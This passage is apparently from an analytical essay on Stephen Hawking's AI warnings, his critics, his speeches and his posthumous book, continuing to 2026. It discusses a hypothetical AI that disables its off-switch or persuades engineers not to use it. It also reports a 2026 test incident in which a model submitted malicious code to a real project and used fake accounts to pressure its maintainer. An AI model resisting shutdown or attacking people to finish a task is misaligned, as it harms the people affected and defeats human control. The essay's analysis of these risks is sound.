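The argument assumes that the AI plans ahead, knows about the switch and can do something about it. A chess program plans ahead, but it considers only moves on the board, so it never tries to stop anyone from closing its window. The argument also assumes that nothing in the AI's goal favours leaving the switch alone. If the company made the AI count any interference with the switch as a loss of more than 330 units, the AI would do better not to interfere. Russell and colleagues call systems that do not resist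 correction "corrigible", and they thought research on them looked tractable. The difficulty is covering every kind of interference. A penalty for disabling the switch would not stop the AI from persuading the engineers never to use it.

Hawking's phrase "whatever goal it has" is therefore too strong, though he did say only that such a drive would "probably" develop. The comparison with ants is limited too, because people choose how to build and train an AI, whereas ants had no say in what people want. Whether people end up in the ants' position depends on how well they can give a machine the goals they intend, and the vacuum cleaner example shows how easily that can go wrong even when the task is as simple as cleaning a floor.

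### The biologist's objection

A biologist on Reddit thought Hawking was treating AI as a new species that would compete with humans for resources. The biologist wrote that living things compete because billions of years of selection have favoured those that reproduce the most. An AI would have no such history, the biologist argued, and there was no reason to suppose it would be interested in reproducing.

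Hawking agreed that people should not assume an AI would have the goals of an evolved creature. He repeated, almost word for word, the answer about Omohundro that he had given to another reader. That answer meets the objection, since the AI in charge of the dams has no evolved drives and still disables the switch. But the biologist had also asked why the threat should outweigh the benefits of creating "a sort of benevolent God", and Hawking did not reply to that.

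The objection was fair to his BBC remark that humans could not compete, which described AI as if it were a rival species. On Reddit he argued that conflict over resources would result from the AI's goals, so he no longer had to assume a struggle between species. This argument is better, and it also does not require a sudden intelligence explosion, because a machine that became very capable over fifty years could have the wrong goals too.

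*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though no real-world harm resulted. In simulated repeats, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked even where, if asked directly, it said that this would harm real people. This gives some support to Hawking's account of competence without malice, since the attack was apparently a means to finish a task. It is not evidence of a drive to survive, and the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated.

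### Mars and the Luddites

Andrew Ng of Baidu was the best-known critic of these warnings among AI researchers. In an interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* in February 2015, he said he saw no "realistic path" from the technology he worked on to the dangers that Musk and Hawking described. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he compared worrying about "evil superintelligence" to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and added that people had not even landed there yet. The Future of Life Institute reported that he made the same comparison at a symposium that December, using Alpha Centauri instead of Mars. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that he was more worried about jobs.

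Hawking's argument was about AI's competence, so the word "evil" misdescribes it. He did not claim that the AI of 2015 was dangerous, and had told a Reddit reader that he was talking about preparing early for something distant. The disagreement was over whether anybody could do useful work on the problem so far ahead. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that working on overpopulation on Mars would be absurd because several other things would have to happen first. It would also be unnecessary, since settlers would see their colony filling up and could stop sending for more people. Research on the AI problem, however, might take decades, and nobody knew how much time there was.

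Ng had a point about the difficulty of preparing for unknown machines, and Open Philanthropy had the same worry about its own grants. But his view of the path to such machines looks much weaker now. Baidu was working on deep learning, and eleven years later a model built with deep learning attempted an attack on a real software project during a test. That is still far from a machine that could end the human race, but much closer than Ng's comparison with Alpha Centauri implied.

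The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, objected to the warnings for a different reason. It argued that alarm distracted people from AI's benefits and could discourage investment. In January 2016, after a public vote, it gave its annual Luddite Award to the "loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had raised alarms about AI (ITIF, 2016). The award is named after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, named Musk and Hawking and accused them of "feverish hand-wringing". Bolton (2016) reported in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* that ITIF conceded the two men were not really Luddites.

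That concession undermines most of the case. Musk had just funded $6 million of AI research, and the people who signed the January letter included the heads of several AI laboratories. Russell and colleagues had already rejected the label "anti-AI". *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a blog post from ACM Ubiquity, published by a computing society, called the awards "dumb", arguing that not all innovation is good. ITIF's fear about investment could at least be tested against later events. Nine months after the award, Hawking remarked that "enormous levels of investment" were pouring into AI.

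### The speech of October 2016

Hawking spoke in Cambridge on 19 October 2016, at the launch of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He began with a joke that people spend a great deal of time studying history, "which, let's face it, is mostly ...", so it was a welcome change to study the future of intelligence (Hawking, 2016, *LCFI Launch*).

Hawking repeated his 2014 argument more briefly. He saw "no deep difference" between what a brain and a computer can achieve, and concluded that computers can in theory match human intelligence and exceed it. He said AI might end disease and poverty, and perhaps repair some of the damage that industrialisation had done to nature. Part of this passage closely follows the wording of the open letter. The dangers he named were autonomous weapons, "new ways for the few to oppress the many" and disruption of the economy. Further in the future,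 AI might develop "a will of its own" that conflicted with ours. That phrase is a step back from his Reddit answers, because it suggests a machine that turns against its makers, whereas the AI in charge of the dams only pursues the goal they gave it.

Hawking said that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to ...", and that nobody yet knew which. For that reason, he and a few others had called in 2014 for more research, and he was "very glad that someone was listening to me!" He deserved some of the credit, though Tegmark had organised the call.

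The Leverhulme Trust funded the centre with a grant of £10 million, more than Musk had pledged. Cambridge ran it with Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. Its task, according to the University of Cambridge (2016), was to bring together researchers from many fields to work with industry and policy-makers on both the risks and the benefits of AI. It planned seven projects for its first three years, on subjects such as the regulation of autonomous weapons, responsible innovation and the transparency of algorithms. Most of the topics announced at the launch were about how people would use AI rather than about machines with the wrong goals. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* reports that Margaret Boden, an AI pioneer on the centre's advisory board, told the same audience that AI's limitations were a grave danger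 if people used it uncritically. Hawking had nearly the opposite worry, that machines would be too good at their work.

Hawking had not really softened his view, although the speech sounds much more hopeful than the BBC interview. The phrase "best or worst" was already in the 2014 article, and he repeated it on Reddit in 2015. The BBC remark was a short reply that focused on the danger, while the speech was for the opening of a research centre, which called for some optimism. He still thought AI could be the last event in the history of civilisation, but he no longer complained that hardly anyone was preparing for it.

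## 2017 to 2026: his last statements, the posthumous book and what became of his warnings

Hawking spoke publicly about AI several times in 2017, the last full year of his life. He often repeated himself, and some of the repeated material came from other people. Much of the same text went into the AI chapter of his last book, which appeared in October 2018, seven months after his death.

### World government

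In March 2017 the City of London gave Hawking its Honorary Freedom, and *The Times* interviewed him for the occasion. He said aggression had once helped people survive, but with modern technology it "may destroy us all by nuclear or biological war". He had made this argument in *Life in the Universe*, but now he also suggested a political remedy. According to Boston 25 News, he said people needed to identify such threats sooner and act on them, which "might mean some form of world government". He added that such a government "might become a tyranny", but said he was still an optimist.

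The only threats Hawking names in the quoted words are nuclear and biological war. Boston 25 News added AI and climate change in its own words. The Christian Science Monitor ran the headline *Stephen Hawking calls for ‘world government’ to stop a robot uprising*, repeating a phrase it had used about Musk's gift in 2015. Hawking had said "might", but the headline of Sulleyman's *Independent* article, *Without a ‘world government’ technology will destroy us, says Stephen Hawking* (2017), made world government a condition of survival. By November, a World Economic Forum article (2017) had him saying that an AI apocalypse was "impending".

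Hawking did not explain why separate governments couldn't do the job. Tegmark had offered a reason a year earlier, in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (Tegmark, 2016). He blamed many of humanity's stubborn problems on bad Nash equilibria, game theory's term for situations where nobody gains by changing course alone, although everyone would gain if all changed together. Two countries might both prefer that nobody rush to build a superintelligence, yet both rush because each expects the other to. A world government could stop them, but if it controlled powerful AI, it would be an extreme case of the "new ways for the few to oppress the many" that Hawking had warned about in Cambridge. A treaty with inspections might also stop them, with less danger of tyranny, though a country can leave a treaty.

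### The speech in Beijing

On 27 April Hawking opened the Global Mobile Internet Conference in Beijing with a video speech. A Chinese science site printed the English text beside a translation, under the title *霍金最新演讲* ("Hawking's latest speech", 2017). In the English, he suggested that everyone "should all stop for a moment" and focus research on AI's benefit to society as well as on making it more capable. In the Chinese, he makes a much stronger demand, that scientific research itself pause and move from making AI more capable to making it benefit society.

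He also said that existing tools for controlling AI, "such as reinforcement learning, and simple utility functions", were inadequate for a superintelligence. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results, and a utility function gives each outcome a score. Hawking gave no argument for this claim, but the example of the AI in charge of the dams supports it, because that AI's score counted only electricity.

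Hawking then recalled his BBC sentence about full AI and the end of the human race, and gave as an example "the ultimate use of powerful autonomous weapons", before turning to the world's roughly 14,000 nuclear weapons. The example changes the meaning of the sentence, which in 2014 was about machines that redesign themselves and supersede people. People could use autonomous weapons to kill each other without anyone building full AI.

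One passage of Hawking's Beijing speech draws on a BBC article from December 2014. The BBC had summarised his view in its own words, writing that he "fears the consequences of creating something that can match or surpass humans", and in Beijing he said this in the first person. The speech also included more hopeful opinions that the article had quoted from Rollo Carpenter. Hawking credited "others" with the belief that people could command the technology "for a decently long time", and replied, "I am not so sure." He repeated, almost word for word and as his own view, Carpenter's remark that nobody can know whether AI will help people infinitely, sideline them or "conceivably" destroy them.

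Whoever drafted the speech evidently used the BBC article. Reusing text made sense because Hawking composed by moving his cheek, but the borrowing misled people. CGTN's *Will AI really lead to human extinction, as Hawking suggested at GMIC?* (2017) reported his warning that AI might "conceivably destroy" humankind. Those words were originally Carpenter's, and he was betting that AI would be a positive force.

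In the questions afterwards, Hawking said that computers' victories at chess and Go showed "no essential difference between the human brain and a computer". He noted that Roger Penrose, whose argument Bishop had used against him in 2014, disagreed. A chess computer can win by checking millions of positions a second, which no brain does, so the victories don't settle that dispute. Hawking's warning required only that a machine can match a human ability without working as a brain does, which the victories do show.

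The last questioner asked whether anything besides an outside catastrophe, such as an asteroid, could make people extinct. Hawking named overpopulation, disease, war, famine, climate change and lack of water. He left out AI, as he had in his list of dangers in the 1990s. Because this was one short answer, the omission is only weak evidence that he did not consider AI the greatest danger.

### *WIRED* and Lisbon

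He sounded darker in an interview with *WIRED* that autumn. "The genie is out of the bottle," he said. "I fear that AI may replace humans altogether." IBTimes UK's *Stephen Hawking warns AI could 'replace humans altogether'* reports his reasoning that, since people design computer viruses, "someone will design AI that improves and replicates itself", which would be "a new form of life".

He had discussed viruses and self-designing machines together in *Life in the Universe*, where the prospect had not alarmed him. The comparison also introduces a danger missing from his anthill example, since the builders of the dam mean no harm but people who write viruses often do. Research on alignment helps a careful laboratory give its AI the right goals, but it would not stop somebody who wanted the wrong ones. The comparison is weak as a prediction because it shows that some people would be willing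 to build such an AI, but not that they would be able to. One person can write a virus, whereas the leading AI systems of the 2020s took large companies and huge computing power.

The World Economic Forum reported him as warning that AI would "soon" become superintelligent. The words it quoted contain no date.

On 6 November 2017 Hawking spoke by video link at the opening of the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. He said that creating effective AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, "Or the worst. We just don't know" (Detrick, 2017, *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty*). He had previously said in Cambridge that AI might develop a will in conflict with ours. In Lisbon he added "and which could destroy us", according to Lucy Ingham (2018), who heard the speech.

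The same speech contains his most hopeful remark on the subject. According to Startup Reporter's *Stephen Hawking Delivers Keynote at Web Summit Opening Night* (2017), he called himself an optimist and said people could create AI that did good and would "work in harmony with us". He advised people to know the dangers, prepare well in advance and use the best possible "practice and management". This was thin advice for dealing with something that could destroy humanity, because nobody in 2017 knew what best practice for a superintelligence would be. He had been franker in Beijing, where he said the tools did not yet exist.

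After Hawking's death, Ingham wrote that headlines had been full of his predictions of doom, while his real view was balanced. That is a fair description of the Lisbon speech, but less so of the *WIRED* interview the week before.

### How the book was made

In the afterword to Hawking's *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), his daughter Lucy writes that he wanted to collect his recent writings in one volume and worked on it in his last year. According to the publisher's note, he kept an enormous archive of speeches, interviews and essays. He died before the book was finished, and his colleagues, family and estate completed it.

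The physicist Kip Thorne, a friend since 1965, wrote the book's introduction. He says that six of Hawking's ten answers are deeply rooted in his science and that the other four "cannot possibly be". The ninth chapter, "Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?", is one of the four. Thorne still found wisdom in those four, but he was conceding a complaint some readers had made in 2014, that Hawking had no special authority on AI.

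### What Hawking argues in the ninth chapter

Hawking begins by arguing that there is no significant difference between how an earthworm's brain works and how a computer computes. He thinks evolution implies that there is also "no qualitative difference" between a worm's brain and a person's. He concludes that computers can, in principle, equal or exceed human intelligence.

Neither premise is secure. He gives no argument for the first. The second seems to rest on the idea that evolution works by small steps, but small steps can add up to something new, such as language, which worms do not have. A few pages later he repeats the better argument from the 2014 article, which does not depend on a comparison with worms. It is that no physical law prevents particles from computing better than they do in a human brain.

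Hawking then forecasts that if computers keep doubling their speed and memory every eighteen months, they are likely to overtake people in intelligence "at some point in the next hundred years". He repeats his warnings about an intelligence explosion and about AI's goals.

In the near term, Hawking worries about autonomous weapons. He recalls the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices that he blames on computerised trading, and asks what a similar crash would look like in defence. It would probably be worse, because a military can't cancel a missile strike the way an exchange can halt trading and cancel mistaken trades.

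He also describes a report to the European Parliament that proposed a kill switch in every robot and considered giving the most capable robots a legal status like that of companies. He remarks that a switch was no help against Hal, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but drops the point because Hal is fictional. He could have kept it, because by his own argument about goals, a capable AI would have a reason to disable the switch.

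At the end of the chapter he reuses a joke he had told John Oliver in June 2014 to answer the question of whether people could always pull the plug. In Last Week Tonight's *Stephen Hawking Extended Interview*, a computer is asked whether there is a God and replies "There is now", and lightning then strikes the plug. In the book the computer fuses the plug itself, which is a better answer to the question because the computer acts to keep itself running.

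In 2001, Hawking said brain implants were urgently needed to keep computers from opposing people. In the chapter, he instead presents them as a means of communication and a treatment for paralysis.

Most of the main passages are older than the book:

| Passage in the chapter | Earlier appearance |
|---|---|
| No physical law against better computing; the message from the aliens | Article with Tegmark, Russell and Wilczek, April 2014 |
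| "There is now" | Interview with John Oliver, June 2014 |
| People "would be superseded" | BBC interview, December 2014 |
| Machines as far above people as people are above snails; the anthill | Reddit, October 2015 |
| Fire extinguishers; getting things right the first time | Tegmark, January 2016 |
| "A will of its own"; the history of stupidity | Cambridge speech, October 2016 |
| "I am not so sure"; the European Parliament; Hal | Beijing speech, April 2017 |

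Just before the joke that ends the chapter, Hawking describes the future as a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people use it. He reportedly said this at the Zeitgeist conference in 2015, though accounts differ on the date. Tegmark built his 2016 essay on the same idea. He argued that people had learned to handle fire and cars from their mistakes, but that with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI they might get only one chance. The book makes the same argument about the same three technologies, in much the same wording. Its opening image of a universe that has "awoken" after 13.8 billion years is also in Tegmark's essay.

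In its acknowledgements, the estate thanks two dozen people for helping to compile the book, but not Tegmark. The chapter does not name him, Carpenter or Hawking's co-authors on the 2014 article. Hawking may well have had Tegmark's approval, since the two had shared material for years. Even so, a reader would take all of it for Hawking's own.

### The reviewer's complaint

The science writer Michael Brooks reviewed the book for the *New Statesman* in *The hawking of Stephen* (Brooks, 2018). He admired the physics but found the remarks on AI "curiously prosaic", such as the statement that a brain connected to the internet "will have all of Wikipedia as its resource". He also could not tell where Hawking's words ended and those of colleagues, family and estate began.

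The first complaint is fair about the sentences he picked, and he could have added the pages on same-day delivery and digital doubles. It is less fair about the anthill analogy, which explains misaligned goals in a few lines that anyone can follow. The warning could be correct even if all of it were prosaic.

His second complaint is more serious, and the sources support it, but the editors were only partly to blame. The mixing had begun while Hawking was alive, as the Beijing speech shows. The editors added inconsistency. In the ninth chapter, Hawking hears the optimists out and is "not so sure", a remark from his April speech. In the tenth, he calls himself an optimist and says he believes that people can create AI that benefits the world, which comes from his November speech. Readers could put the difference down to a change of mood when the remarks were six months apart, but in the book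 they are a few pages apart and nobody explains it.

### A hundred years and a few small institutes

Hawking's forecast covers a century, so it would be correct whether machines overtook people in 2030 or 2110. It is bolder than his prediction at the White House in 1998 that little of this would happen within a hundred years. It also fits his advice on Reddit not to trust anyone who was sure whether it would happen in their lifetime.

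In November 2026, eight years after the book, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, Aaronson reports. Mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than a century. Machines have therefore overtaken people at some of the hardest intellectual work, although people still took part in AI research at the time and no system surpassed them at everything. Hawking's estimate of a hundred years now looks cautious for the rest, but his reasoning has aged less well, because he still derived the date from Moore's law.

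He also writes that little serious research had gone into the risks "outside a few small non-profit institutes", though his next paragraph begins, "Fortunately, this is now changing." The sentence about research dates from 2014 and was out of date by 2018. Tegmark had written in January 2016 that large numbers of AI researchers were working on the problem with many millions of dollars in donations. He was praising a movement he had helped to start, but the 37 grants of 2015 support his claim.

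By 2026 the British government had an institute that tested the most capable models, and Anthropic and other AI companies did safety research of their own. The complaint that hardly anyone was working on the problem no longer holds. But the work may not be enough, since one of the models the institute tested attacked a real software project.

### His name since 2018

In September 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, Hachette published the chapters on AI and extraterrestrial life as a £5.99 paperback, Hawking's *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* The publisher describes the text as taken from the original book, so the paperback repeated the old line about a few small institutes.

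Hawking lived for more than three years after the BBC sentence of December 2014 and spoke about AI many times in that period, though later headlines often present that sentence as his "final warning". Among his public statements, the label would better fit the Lisbon speech, in which he said he was an optimist.

Hawking had told a questioner in Beijing that "we must make sure we control AI not it us". On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that it might soon improve itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026). Burnham shared Hawking's demand and fear, but that does not show that his policy came from Hawking. Good had raised the question of control in 1965, and by 2026 Kaplan and others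 who build AI were giving the same warning.
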